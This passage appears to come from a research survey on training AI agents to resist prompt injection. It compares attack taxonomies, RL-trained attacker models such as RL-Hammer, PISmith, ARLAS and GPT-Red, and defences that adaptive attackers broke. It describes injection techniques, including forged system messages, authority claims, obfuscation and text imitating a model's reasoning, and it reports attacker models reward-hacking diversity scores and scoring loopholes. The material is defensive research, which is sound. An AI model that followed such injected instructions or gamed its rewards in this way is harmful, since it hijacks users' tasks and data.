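Frequency weighting gives the lowest average attack success, but it leaves the calendar attack almost as effective as before, and attackers can switch to that attack. Failure weighting protects best against such a switch, but it protects less well against today's attacks.

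Failure weighting also depends on good measurements. If the builder tests each cell only ten times, a cell with a true attack success rate of 10% will show no failures about 35% of the time and would then get no examples. A broken page can cause the opposite error. If the builder counts every unfinished task as a failure, the cell with the broken page will get too many examples.

A sensible compromise is to give every cell a minimum number of examples and give more of the rest to cells where the agent fails more often. In the invented case, splitting the budget equally between uniform and failure-weighted sampling gives an average of 4.5% and 18% in the worst cell. *BrowseSafe++* uses a similar rule in its search program, which looks for attacks that work on a particular agent. The program groups attempts by strategy and by the part of the goal they missed, then favours the groups that have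 come closest to success, with a bonus for those it has tried less often. *BrowseSafe++* uses the program to test agents, but the same rule could decide which cells get the next batch of training examples.

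## Does variety of attack technique matter more than the number of attacks?

An automated attacker can write thousands of injections for a training set, but many of them may be the same trick reworded. Experiments from 2026 suggest that these rewordings add little resistance to unfamiliar tricks, and that training on fewer attacks can produce a more resistant agent than training on more. The experiments are small, and none of those on prompt injection varies the number of attacks separately from their variety.

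### Six ways to construct an injection

The kettle review presents its request for a tea towel as a shop rule. Without changing this technique, an attacker could move the request to change its placement, ask for the user's address to change the goal, or call the rule a store policy to change only the wording. To change the technique, the attacker could drop the rule and format the text to look like a message from the user.

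Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, built a taxonomy called PIAtlas around technique alone. They hold the attacker's request fixed and ask which other parts of the text an attacker could change to make the model comply. They find six such parts, and each defines a class:

| Class | What the attacker changes | In the kettle review | Techniques |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction manipulation | The command itself | Makes the towel a step in comparing the kettles | 7 |
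| Structural spoofing | The apparent source | Imitates the format of a system message | 5 |
| Obfuscation | How readable the text is | Puts the request in code or another language | 8 |
| Social engineering | The reason to comply | Claims authority or urgency | 7 |
| Scenario framing | The situation | Tells the agent it is playing a game | 4 |
| Output coercion | The form of the response | Forbids the agent to refuse | 3 |

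A claim of authority in ordinary prose, such as the shop rule, is social engineering. The same claim inside a forged system notice is structural spoofing. Hiding a request in an HTML comment counts as placement, but invisible characters that reach the model count as obfuscation because they change the text it reads.

The six classes contain 34 techniques and, in the published version, 131 sub-techniques. AutoPI, an attack tool from the same two researchers, uses a snapshot with 132 sub-techniques because they added an entry for a technique that had none. They describe six as an approximation, though none of the 1,488 categories in 44 earlier schemes needed a seventh class.

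A language model then labelled 8,663 attack templates, just over half from benchmarks and the rest from a competition against a live defence. On a sample of 300, its labels closely matched those of one of the taxonomy's designers. The median benchmark template combines three techniques from two classes. The usual benchmarks for agents include only two to four of the six classes, so an agent can do well on a benchmark without ever facing, say, an encoded instruction.

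### When more attacks produce a weaker agent

The experiments in this section are on trained agents, not guard models, and these agents call software tools instead of browsing the web. Most of the tests use AgentDojo, a public benchmark of simulated banking, travel, office and chat tasks.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced a training method called RETA in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*. In a pilot study, they trained a small agent, Qwen3-4B, on fixed attack templates plus attacks from RL-Hammer, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to train one language model to attack another. The generated attacks clustered on two templates. On one attack family absent from the training data, attacks succeeded in 108 of 420 cases (25.7%) before training and 129 (30.7%) afterwards, an increase small enough that another training run might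 not repeat it.

The average over five unseen families fell instead, from 33.3% to 19.6%. But the generated attacks had clustered on two of those five templates, so those two were not really new. Clean completion also fell, from 61.9% to 49.5%. The pilot compares an agent before and after narrow training, so it can't show how the same agent would have done after training on more varied attacks.

A second experiment, from November 2026, directly compares two collections of attacks. It is part of the work on PIPETTE, a training method described in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026). The researchers ran RL-Hammer and a similar tool introduced in *PISmith* (Yin, Geng and colleagues, 2026) against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. They then used reinforcement learning to train one copy of the model on each tool's working attacks, and tested both copies against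 three unseen attacks.

| | PISmith's attacks | RL-Hammer's attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Practice tasks broken | 385 of 560 | 187 of 560 |
| Working attacks collected | 7,132 | 4,282 |
| Test tasks hijacked by the worst of three unseen attacks | 19 of 40 | 11 of 40 |

The larger collection also covered about twice as many practice tasks, but the agent trained on it was still easier to hijack. The researchers chose the 40 test tasks because simple attacks had already worked on them when the model had no protection, so the figures are a poor guide to how often attacks would succeed on ordinary tasks.

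A gap of eight tasks in 40 is not conclusive. If the two agents were equally easy to hijack and the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups the team tried, which makes chance a less likely explanation. But single runs can mislead badly. *Large Empirical Case Study* (2026) reports 28 automated attack experiments on GPT-4o-mini in which changing only the random seed produced an eightfold spread in outcomes.

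The cause of the difference is also uncertain because the two collections came from different tools and may differ in difficulty and style as well as variety. By the researchers' measure, both gained little variety after the early part of training, so RL-Hammer's smaller collection was not especially varied either. The comparison is good evidence that the number of working attacks poorly predicts a collection's value, but weaker evidence that variety explains the difference.

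RETA and PIPETTE do not independently confirm each other, because both come from the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology, and they share a model and a benchmark. A finding from Anthropic also suggests that variety matters, although it concerns carriers (the places where injections appear) rather than attack techniques. *AUTOPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) reports that Anthropic found that training Claude to recognise injections in tool results made early versions more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes.

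### Why attack generators repeat themselves

Suppose an attacker can present a request as a shop rule, which works 40% of the time, or forge a message from the user, which works 20% of the time. A thousand attempts with the shop rule give 400 working attacks, while splitting the attempts evenly between the two techniques gives 300. A tool rewarded for each success will therefore stop forging messages, although the agent needs practice against both techniques. The narrower collection is also a third larger, so it looks better by the usual measure, the number of working attacks.

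Reinforcement learning strengthens this tendency. As He and colleagues explain, once one wording works, each update makes similar text more likely and less successful alternatives rarer.

The style an attacker settles on depends partly on its target. *Heads of Security* (2026) compares example attacks from two RL-Hammer attackers with the same goals but different targets. One wrote long injections that kept repeating the request, while the other wrote shorter ones that claimed permission had already been given and dictated the format of the reply. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker to manipulate an agent through conversation, and its attacks converged on short, instruction-like text. Damianakis and Psounis report that OpenAI's GPT-Red also narrowed to a few strategies when it trained against a single defender.

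A builder could use this dependence to get more variety by training several attackers against different models and pooling their attacks. *Large Empirical Case Study* supports the idea, since groups of attackers found more types of attack than a single attacker did.

Attacks can take a while to become less varied. Tava (2026) measured this in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, where an attacker and a defender trained in turn for 12 rounds. The attacks were jailbreaks, which try to make a model break its own safety rules, rather than prompt injections. Tava represented each attack's meaning as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculated the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same goal. Dividing that by the same average for the untrained attacker gives a score where 1 means no loss of variety and 0.75 means a loss of a quarter.

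| Run | Round 4 | Round 8 | Round 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.08 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.63 |

Tava decided in advance to count a loss of variety only if the whole 95% confidence interval lay below 0.75 and the attacks still worked. None of the three runs met that standard at round 4 or 8, although run 1 missed it by only 0.004 at round 8. All three met it at round 12. In two runs, variety rose at first.

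The early checks are therefore poor evidence against narrowing in general, but they suggest that a short training run may avoid most of it. The final figures also need caution, because Tava decided when to stop after seeing intervals fall below 0.75. In addition, the attacks grew longer during training, and longer texts tend to look more alike under this measure. Adjusting for length gives ratios of 0.68 to 0.72, with intervals that extend above 0.75.

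Attacks became more successful but less varied as training progressed. Across Tava's three runs, the first three updates produced 541 successful attacks and the last three produced 5,616. Attacks framed as fiction or a hypothetical made up 14% of the early successes and 63% of the late ones. A collection of every successful attack would therefore consist mostly of late, repetitive ones. Taking equal numbers from each stage of training would be an easy improvement.

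### Capital letters and other false variety

Both PISmith and RL-Hammer include checks meant to encourage variety, but Zorz reports that these checks measure differences in wording. *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* (2025), which introduced RL-Hammer, found that attackers tend to "reward-hack" diversity objectives, earning the reward without becoming usefully more varied. RL-Hammer did this by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text.

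An attacker can change the wording of a ten-word request for a tea towel without changing the trick the agent faces. If the attacker puts the request in capitals, a case-sensitive comparison finds no words in common with the original and counts the attack as completely new. If the attacker adds ten words about the weather, half the text is new.

Comparing embeddings reduces the effect of differences in capitalization, but it measures similarity in meaning rather than in attack technique. Two injections posing as shop rules may be far apart because one is about tea towels and the other about passwords, even though the technique is identical. Two requests for a tea towel may be close together even though one claims urgency and the other forges a message from the user.

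A more direct measure is technique coverage, the share of techniques in a taxonomy with at least one successful injection. Changing an injection's capitalization doesn't raise it. But coverage ignores how evenly successes are spread across techniques, since a technique with one success counts as much as one with 400. Damianakis and Psounis therefore also report how much the techniques in pairs of successful injections differ on average, from 0 (always the same techniques) to 1 (never any in common).

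### Paying the attacker for new techniques

RETA's attacker earns one reward for a successful attack and a smaller one for a strategy that earlier attacks don't explain. The second reward works as follows:

1. A language model reads each injection and writes a short explanation of its strategy.
2. An embedding model turns each explanation into a list of numbers. An algorithm then looks for a small dictionary of basic strategies from which it can approximately rebuild all the explanations, using only a few strategies for each.
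3. For a new injection, the program selects up to five dictionary entries that best rebuild its explanation. A judge model scores from 1 to 5 how fully they account for the attack.
4. The attacker's reward is 1 − (score − 1)/4, so a fully explained attack earns 0 and an unexplained one earns 1.
5. Every 50 training steps, the program adds successful attacks that scored 1 or 2 and learns the dictionary again.

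In symbols, the columns of X are the explanations, V contains the dictionary entries, and A records how much of each entry goes into each explanation. The algorithm solves:

- minimise over V and A: ½‖X − VA‖² + α‖A‖₁

The first term is the error in rebuilding the explanations. The second penalises using many entries at once, and α sets the strength of the penalty. Limits on the size of the entries stop the algorithm from avoiding the penalty by making them larger.

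Suppose the dictionary already covers shop rules. A new shop rule about mattresses might score 5 but earn nothing for variety, while the first forged user message might score 1 but earn the full amount for variety. If the forgery works, it is added to the next dictionary, and repeating it soon earns little.

He and colleagues tested this reward by running RL-Hammer with and without it for five phases of 50 steps. They trained a fresh agent on each phase's attacks and tested it on an unseen attack family. Without the reward, the attack success rate rose from 20% for the first phase's agent to 25% for the last. With it, the rate fell from 50% to 20%. The trend clearly favours the reward, but the final gap is only five points, and the last agent from the run with the reward did no better than the first agent from the run without it.

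PIPETTE sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacker an extra reward only when an attack succeeds with a new technique. RETA's attacker can get the variety reward even when an attack fails, although success counts for more.

According to Zorz, fixed attacks succeeded in less than 0.5% of attempts on average against two small agents trained with PIPETTE. Attackers that rewrote their injections over about 250 tries succeeded at up to 10% of the 40 weak spots across three models. Qwen3-4B's task completion rate without attacks rose from 61.86% to 64.95%. Both methods also train the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request, so their final results don't measure the effect of variety alone.

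RETA's partial versions help separate the effect of attack variety from the effect of the number of attacks. The table gives attack success rates for Qwen3-4B. For the fixed attacks, the rates are averages over five unseen families. The adaptive attacker, Genetic Search, revises its injections over many attempts on 40 vulnerable tasks.

| Training | Unseen fixed attacks | Adaptive attacker | Clean completion |
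|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% | 61.9% |
| Fixed templates only | 26.0% | 50.0% | 44.3% |
| Templates and clustered attacks | 19.6% | 40.0% | 49.5% |
| Templates and clustered attacks, with reasoning about the user's task | 4.2% | 27.5% | 54.6% |
| Attacks generated with the variety reward | 4.2% | 17.5% | 55.7% |
| Full RETA | 2.9% | 7.5% | 60.8% |

Against unseen fixed attacks, teaching the agent to reason about the user's task helped as much as training it on varied attacks. Training on varied attacks worked better against the adaptive attacker, which hijacked 7 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the agent taught to reason. The training methods also differ between rows, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of variety, but they suggest that a builder shouldn't rely on variety alone.

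### Working through a catalogue

AutoPI works through PIAtlas entry by entry, so it doesn't need a reward for variety. For each test scenario, a language model writes one injection for each of the 132 sub-techniques. If an injection fails, a judge model explains why, and the language model can try up to three more versions of the same sub-technique. Including one fixed attack at the start, AutoPI makes at most 1 + 132 × 4 = 529 attempts per scenario, and it stops at the first success.

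Damianakis and Psounis compared AutoPI with three other adaptive attackers on AgentDojo, with Qwen3.6-35B as the target. The success column gives the share of scenarios each attacker broke using roughly equal compute. The technique counts for the other three attackers come from longer runs, which gives them some advantage.

| Attacker | Techniques with a success | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|
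| AutoPI, full sweep | 31 of 34 | 42.9% |
| AutoPI, reworking one strong attack | 20 of 34 | 68.2% |
| PIMiner | 22 of 34 | 57.3% |
| Climbing the Hill | 21 of 34 | 84.1% |
| AutoDojo | 21 of 34 | 62.2% (three of four task groups) |

The trade-off is clearest in the first two rows, where the same tool with the same writer can break more scenarios or find more techniques, depending on how it searches. Climbing the Hill broke the most scenarios, but over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. Its successful attacks differed from one another by an average of 0.33 on the 0-to-1 scale, compared with 0.75 for AutoPI's sweep.

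AutoPI has an advantage because the same taxonomy guides its search and supplies the score. A language model labels every attack from its text alone, without being told which tool wrote it, which reduces that advantage but doesn't remove it. With 98 successes from each attacker, AutoPI's lead over PIMiner shrinks, with 22.9 techniques to PIMiner's 20.4. On a second benchmark, with only 41 scenarios, PIMiner and Climbing the Hill covered more techniques than AutoPI at equal sample sizes, partly because PIMiner uses about five techniques per injection and AutoPI uses fewer than two.

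The sweep also produces little training material when the target is already resistant. It succeeded in 6 of 97 scenarios against Claude Haiku 5.5. Nobody has yet trained an agent on AutoPI's attacks, so its wider coverage is only a promising sign.

A ready-made database of attack strategies may matter less as attackers improve. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) found that such a database helped a weaker attacker more than a stronger one. But a capable attacker can still overlook a technique that works. Damianakis and Psounis cite a Google DeepMind test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but in only 36% when the attacker had to use forged conversation turns.

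### When two attack types were enough

The best argument for training on only a few types of attack comes from SecAlign, an earlier defence that uses preference training. SecAlign used two simple attack types and reported resistance to stronger attacks that the model had never seen. If a model learns to ignore instructions in retrieved text in general, it may need few examples of each type of attack.

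Tests by He and colleagues partly support this view. Meta SecAlign, the method's successor, also trains on templates and nearly matched RETA on unseen fixed attacks. The adaptive columns below combine six attackers, each with 40 vulnerable tasks.

| Agent | Meta SecAlign, fixed | RETA, fixed | Meta SecAlign, adaptive | RETA, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 3.5% | 2.9% | 30 of 240 | 7 of 240 |
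| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.7% | 1.8% | 12 of 240 | 9 of 240 |

RETA's clear advantage is on Qwen3-4B against attackers that revise their injections, but it came with a lower task completion rate. Under those attacks, the RETA agent finished 55.8% of the user's tasks, compared with 69.2% for the Meta SecAlign agent. Other adaptive attackers have since broken Meta SecAlign.

Narrow training can therefore carry over to unfamiliar fixed attacks, and the case for variety is strongest when an attacker can keep searching for a technique that works. The most relevant controlled evidence comes from research on jailbreaks. According to Damianakis and Psounis's summary, Dabas and colleagues' *Adversarial Déjà Vu* (2026) found that, with the amount of training data held constant, resistance to unseen attacks improved as the data covered more attack skills.

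A builder with 7,000 working prompt injections could label them by technique, limit how many use each common technique, and replace the excess with attacks that use techniques with few or no examples. Comparing an agent trained on this set with one trained on 7,000 unsorted attacks would show whether the sorting was worth the effort.

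## How are attacker models trained to write the injections?

Training on a fixed set of injections can make a model look far more resistant than it is. Several defences built this way stopped almost every attack in their developers' tests, then failed when attackers adjusted to them. Developers have responded by training attacker models, which can keep producing new injections as the agent improves.

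### Defences that failed once attackers adapted

StruQ, SecAlign and Meta SecAlign are related defences that fine-tune a model on injections prepared in advance. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested StruQ, Meta SecAlign and ten other defences against adaptive attackers, but did not test the original SecAlign.

Nasr and colleagues tested StruQ with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. As in the developers' own tests, the attacker tried to make the model print a set phrase in place of its answer. It succeeded in every case, mostly by imitating system messages. Meta SecAlign's reported attack success rate was 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but it rose to 96% when a search program used a language model to keep rewriting the most promising injections.

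Guard models did little better. The search program, which had the advantage of seeing each guard's confidence score, succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% of the time against a fourth, PIGuard. Human attackers did better than the program, which succeeded in 69% of a selection of scenarios and defences. The entrants in a competition with over 500 participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

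Nasr and colleagues compare these failures with earlier work on image classifiers, which attackers fool by altering a few pixels. Training classifiers on alterations computed beforehand gave little protection. Classifiers became meaningfully resistant only when training kept computing new alterations against the current version of the model, and they resisted only the kinds of alteration used in training.

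Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken at all, so the 96% figure doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed. Someone who plants an injection in a kettle review usually can't see how a stranger's agent responds to it, although they may be able to practise on their own copy of the agent.

Even for a single defence, Meta SecAlign, attack success rates vary widely. The rate was 12.5% in adaptive tests by He and colleagues on a small agent, while Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, report 21.88% on AgentDojo for a version with 70 billion parameters. Chen, Zhang and Tramèr also point out that the search program used by Nasr and colleagues has access to the target's full output, which they consider unrealistic for most injections. An adaptive attacker's success rate therefore depends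 on what information it has and how many tries it gets, as well as on the defence.

### Four kinds of attacker

The simplest attacker is a hand-written template with a slot for the request. It takes almost no compute to run, but every injection it produces uses the same trick.

A prompted language model is more flexible. It writes an injection, reads the target's response and tries again, but its weights never change, so it starts from scratch on each new page.

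Reinforcement learning changes the attacker's weights, so the attacker can apply what it learned on one page to another. In the simplest setup, which RL-Hammer and PISmith both use, the target is frozen, so only the attacker learns.

In the fourth arrangement, the attacker and the agent train together. As the agent improves, the attacker needs stronger injections to succeed, so the training data gets harder over time. This is self-play, the method used to train Go programs by having them play against themselves, except that here the two sides have different jobs.

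Yin and colleagues compared the first three kinds on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta SecAlign. The tests involved answering questions and summarising documents, without web browsing. Each figure is the share of single attempts that succeeded, averaged over 13 test sets.

| Attacker | Kind | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | Template | 4% |
| Several templates combined | Template | 7% |
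| TAP | Prompted model | 11% |
| PAIR | Prompted model | 16% |
| Strategy | Prompted model | 21% |
| Standard reinforcement learning | Trained, frozen target | 5% |
| RL-Hammer | Trained, frozen targets | 48% |
| PISmith | Trained, frozen target | 87% |

PISmith's attacker trained on only 100 examples from one test set and still worked on the other 12, while the prompted models had to search separately for an attack on each example. An attacker trained with standard reinforcement learning did no better than a template, because it hardly ever received a reward.

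### When almost every attempt fails

The attacker's basic reward is 1 if the target carries out the injected request and 0 if it doesn't, so nearly every reward is 0 against a resistant target.

The usual training method, group relative policy optimisation, generates several injections for the same page and compares their rewards. If rᵢ is the reward for one injection, r̄ the average for the group and σ the standard deviation, then the weight of that injection in the next update is:

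- Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) ÷ σ

Suppose the attacker writes ten injections for the kettle page and one succeeds. The average reward is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the successful injection gets a weight of 3 and each failure gets −0.33. If all ten fail, every weight is zero and the attacker gets no training signal. When one injection in a thousand works, only about 1% of groups of ten contain a success.

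When successes are rare, the attacker also settles on one wording sooner. Yin and colleagues keep it exploring by adding a bonus for less predictable text, but only when the attacker's variety drops below a set level. Without that limit, the attacker could earn the bonus by writing gibberish.

They also increase the weight of successful injections when successes are rare. Below a chosen success rate τ, the program multiplies the weight by:

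- 1 + (m − 1) × (τ − r̄) ÷ τ

Here m is the largest multiplier allowed. With m = 5 and, for illustration, τ = 0.5, the multiplier for the successful kettle injection is 4.2, which raises its weight from 3 to 12.6. The attack success rate was 9% with this multiplier alone, 57% with the variety bonus alone, and 87% with both.

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr give the attacker model partial credit for failed injections. Their tool, AutoInject, keeps the best injection so far and uses a second language model to judge whether each new one looks more likely to succeed. The probability that the second model assigns to "yes" becomes part of the reward, so two failed injections can get different scores and the attacker can learn from the difference. Because the second model may be wrong about what would work, AutoInject gives its judgments less weight once real successes appear.

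The attacker in AutoInject has only 1.5 billion parameters. On AgentDojo, its attacks succeeded 58.0% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash, compared with 23.6% for the best template. Against GPT-5-nano, the rates were 11.5% and 1.6%.

AutoInject can also reward the attacker when the agent finishes the user's task. With that reward, GPT-5-nano completed 90.2% of tasks under attack and 80.4% without an attack. The injections may contain hints that help the agent, or AutoInject may have kept the attempts that went well, since it stops searching once both the attack and the task succeed.

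### ARLAS trains both sides

In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Agent Safety*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a web agent and an attacker together. Their method, ARLAS, uses BrowserGym, a collection of interactive web tasks in which the agent receives each page as an accessibility tree. The researchers gave the agent invented personal details, such as an address and a password, which the attacker tried to make it reveal.

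At every step the attacker reads the task and the page and writes an injection, which the program inserts at a random line. The agent then chooses an action. An episode lasts at most five steps, and both models get their rewards at the end:

| How the episode ends | Attacker | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent reveals personal details | +1 | −1 |
| The agent completes the task | −1 | +1 |
| The agent fails or runs out of steps | −1 | −1 |

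The last row means that the attacker gains nothing by confusing the agent or blocking its task, and that the agent can't earn a reward by refusing to act. *AdvSim2Real* instead uses a success-flip reward, which the attacker earns for any failure that the attack appears to cause.

A program detects leaks by searching the agent's actions for the personal details. This search is exact and takes little compute, but it would miss a password that the agent had encoded or spelled backwards. It also works only for tasks that don't require those details. On a real checkout page, it would report a leak when the agent entered an address as the user wanted.

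ARLAS deals with rare rewards by first training both the agent and the attacker on successful examples. Larger models from the same families generated 10,000 episodes, and the researchers kept those in which the agent or the attacker achieved its goal. The smaller models learned to imitate the successful side, and were then trained with reinforcement learning on 128 tasks, with 16 attempts at each.

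An agent trained only against the latest attacker can forget how to resist earlier attacks. It might learn to resist injections posing as shop rules, then lose that ability while it practises on forged messages from the user, so the attacker can return to shop rules. To prevent this, ARLAS saves a copy of the attacker after every round and draws the agent's opponent at random from all the copies. The attacker always faces the newest agent, since beating an old one would teach it little.

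With equal sampling, the newest attacker appears in only about one episode in 15 by round 15, so the agent gets little practice against the attacks it currently handles worst. *AdvSim2Real* reserves half its training mixture for new attacks. It also includes clean tasks, whereas ARLAS includes an attacker in every training episode.

On BrowserGym tasks that neither model had seen, agents from later in training leaked less and completed more tasks against any given attacker, and later attackers did better against any given agent. When the researchers paired an agent and an attacker from the same stage of training, the attack success rate rose as training went on, so the attacker was improving faster. The final agent was safer than all the comparison agents, whichever attacker it faced. Without an attack, it completed about as many tasks as an agent trained only to complete tasks.

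Wang and colleagues also tested the agents on AgentDojo without further training, and the results were much weaker. The attack success rate is the share of episodes in which the attack succeeded.

| Agent | Training | Attack success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | None | 6.3% | 24.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Tasks only | 8.0% | 21.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B | Prompted attacker | 6.5% | 25.7% |
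| Gemma 3 12B | ARLAS, latest attacker only | 6.6% | 23.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | SPAG | 5.4% | 26.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | ARLAS | 5.4% | 25.8% |
| Qwen3 14B | None | 1.6% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3 14B | ARLAS | 1.4% | 31.2% |

ARLAS lowered the attack success rate by 0.9 points for one model and 0.2 for the other. Both rates were already low, which left little room for improvement. Even so, these reductions are small given that the training made a clear difference on BrowserGym.

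Wang and colleagues conclude that practising against past attackers is critical, because the version of ARLAS trained without them showed no improvement on the AgentDojo benchmark. However, SPAG, a self-play method they adapted for web tasks, matched ARLAS on AgentDojo without using past attackers. The BrowserGym results are better evidence for keeping past attackers, because there ARLAS beat both SPAG and the version trained without them.

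ARLAS also reports that the attacks became more varied during training, measured by the average distance between their embeddings. This is compatible with Tava's finding that attackers produce less varied attacks over time, because ARLAS pools the attacks from every round so far, and that pool can become more varied even if each new attacker repeats itself. Keeping old attackers is useful because they add variety that a new attacker may lack.

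### The Atlas attacker

In the set-up OpenAI described for ChatGPT Atlas in December 2025, a simulator tests each injection and returns the agent's actions and its private reasoning, which OpenAI doesn't show to users. An internal attacker can use this reasoning to identify why an injection failed, whereas an outsider usually sees only that the injection failed.

OpenAI chose reinforcement learning to train its attacker model partly because the harmful tasks are long. The attacker led the agent through harmful workflows of tens or hundreds of steps, while most earlier automated attackers had only gotten agents to output a set phrase or make a single unwanted tool call. It also found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports.

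Training then prioritized the attacks that still worked on the current agent. OpenAI also used the records of successful attacks to improve its monitoring and the agent's safety instructions. It published no attack success rates for the agent before and after this work, so its account doesn't show how much the method helped.

### How GPT-Red turns ordinary tasks into attacks

GPT-Red, which OpenAI described in July 2026, extends the approach well beyond the browser. OpenAI starts with tasks it already uses to train agents and adds a place for an attack. In a kettle-shopping task, for instance, the program could pause the agent when it opens the reviews, let the attacker edit one, and then let the agent continue.

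This provides a huge range of realistic tasks, most of which already have a way to check the result. It also lets any new skill OpenAI trains become a setting for attacks. The text-based settings cover web browsing, email and calendar services, function calls defined by other developers, and coding.

The attacker may change one tool response or a few unprivileged files. For example, it can replace a single search result or add a document to a folder, but it can't alter the search tool or the file in which a user keeps standing instructions for a coding agent. It normally sees the user's latest message and the original content where the attack will go. It can also query the target a limited number of times, and sometimes it sees the target's full transcript and the probability of each word, which is information few real attackers would have.

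For screenshots, GPT-Red uses an image generator and must submit a finished picture. On a web page, it can change only a region chosen in advance, such as a banner ad or a block of comments. In a document task, it produced a convincing coffee-shop receipt with a fraudulent web address. OpenAI says GPT-Red has had less training on images than on text.

### The seven steps of self-play

Each round of training works as follows:

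1. The program picks a task, a starting set of files and a target model.
2. It chooses where the attack will go and what the attacker should achieve, such as getting the agent to send out a password.
3. The attacker writes injections, tests them on the target and submits one. The program discards the test runs.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack follows the rules. If it doesn't, the attacker's reward is 0.
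5. The program inserts the attack and resumes the agent's work from that point.
6. It checks separately whether the attack succeeded and whether the agent completed the user's task.
7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

The testing in step 3 makes each attempt more useful. In a trial with an untrained attacker, OpenAI compared repeatedly revising one attack with writing the same number of independent attacks. Revision succeeded more often, and the gap widened as the number of attempts increased. The trial tested attacks by users trying to override a developer's rules, not injections in web content.

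The attacker's methods changed during training. Early attacks told the agent to ignore its instructions. Later ones included text that imitated the agent's reasoning, and some agents treated that text as a conclusion they had already reached. A fixed set of attacks collected early in training would not have included these later ones.

OpenAI also tested whether training the attacker helped. It trained a smaller GPT-5-series model against a prompted attacker, a prompted attacker that could query the model, and an attacker that trained alongside the model (self-play). Self-play produced the fastest improvement and the most resistant model. The attacks were again attempts to override a developer's rules, so the result supports self-play in general more than self-play on web pages.

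### One defender is too few

An attacker trained against a single target can succeed by exploiting one of its quirks. Such attacks may not work against other models, and an agent that trains on them learns to fix only that quirk. GPT-Red tended to narrow to a few strategies when it trained against a single defender. This got worse when OpenAI froze the defender, because GPT-Red became good mainly at beating that one model.

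OpenAI therefore used many defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one may fail on the next, so the attacker has to test each model to find its weakness. In an experiment with nine frozen defenders, the researchers tried the attacks that had succeeded on each model on the other eight. Many failed, which suggests the attacker had adapted to each model.

The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5 and trained against a range of OpenAI's earlier models. Its attacks also worked on GPT versions it had never trained against. But all of these targets were OpenAI models, so they may share weaknesses or strengths that other developers' agents don't have.

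### Attacks that break the rules

An attacker model will exploit any loophole that earns a reward. If it could rewrite the search tool's output, it could make the agent fail in ways that no web page could. The agent would then train on attacks it will never encounter instead of realistic ones.

OpenAI limits this by fixing in advance where the attack goes. Programs check the attack's length and format. For example, an email has to fit into the email field, and a tool response may have to match the expected structure. Language models check rules that are harder to express in code.

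Loopholes in the scoring are harder to close. In one of OpenAI's tasks, the developer had banned symbols and pictograms, and the attacker asked for an answer in Chinese. The scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation, though the developer presumably meant emoji. An agent trained on that result would learn to avoid Chinese, which has nothing to do with security.

Language models are no safer as judges, because an attacker can learn to fool them too. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked all their successful attacks by hand. Manual checking is practical for a published experiment but not for millions of training runs.

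### What GPT-5.6 could resist

OpenAI had used earlier versions of GPT-Red in training since GPT-5.2. For GPT-5.6, it trained on the weaker half of a collection of GPT-Red's attacks and kept the stronger half for testing. It also held back all the attacks on coding agents and one dataset from each area, such as web search.

| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| Strongest attacks, unfamiliar datasets and coding | Resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
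| New attacks by GPT-Red in scenarios from a 2025 competition | Succeeded in under 4% of attempts |
| Attacks that people wrote for that competition | Resisted 100%, after correcting one scoring error |

The first row is the hardest test because it includes attacks chosen for their success against other models. OpenAI says that scoring mistakes and ambiguous tasks keep some of these figures below 100%, so not every case counted against the model was a successful attack. The results show that GPT-5.6 can resist many attacks in areas where it had no such training.

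In the second row, the attacker is the same model that supplied the training attacks. GPT-5.6 was trained extensively against that model's style, so a different attacker might do better. The human attacks in the third row are independent of GPT-Red, but people wrote them for older models and couldn't revise them for this one. None of the tests includes a new group of people trying to break GPT-5.6 itself.

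The biggest reported improvement was against attacks that imitate a model's reasoning. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. The attacks in this test were again attempts to override a developer's rules, and the two models differ in much more than their exposure to GPT-Red.

Splitting the attacks into a weaker and a stronger half also implies that at least some of GPT-5.6's training used a stored collection of attacks. If so, the attacker adapted to a series of earlier models but not continuously to GPT-5.6. By Nasr and colleagues' argument, this approach is less reliable than generating attacks against the current model throughout training. A large, regularly updated collection may make up for some of the difference.

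### Google's attackers for Gemini

Google DeepMind published its approach about a year before GPT-Red. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes four automated attacks that the company used to test how Gemini handles untrusted data. The company then fine-tuned Gemini on realistic scenarios containing effective injections from its automated attackers, according to *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025).

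This training lowered the success rate of old attacks from 92% to 18%. Attackers that adapted to the newly trained model succeeded much more often than that, so the training worked best on the attacks it already covered. This is the same pattern as with Meta SecAlign, although here the developer found and published it.

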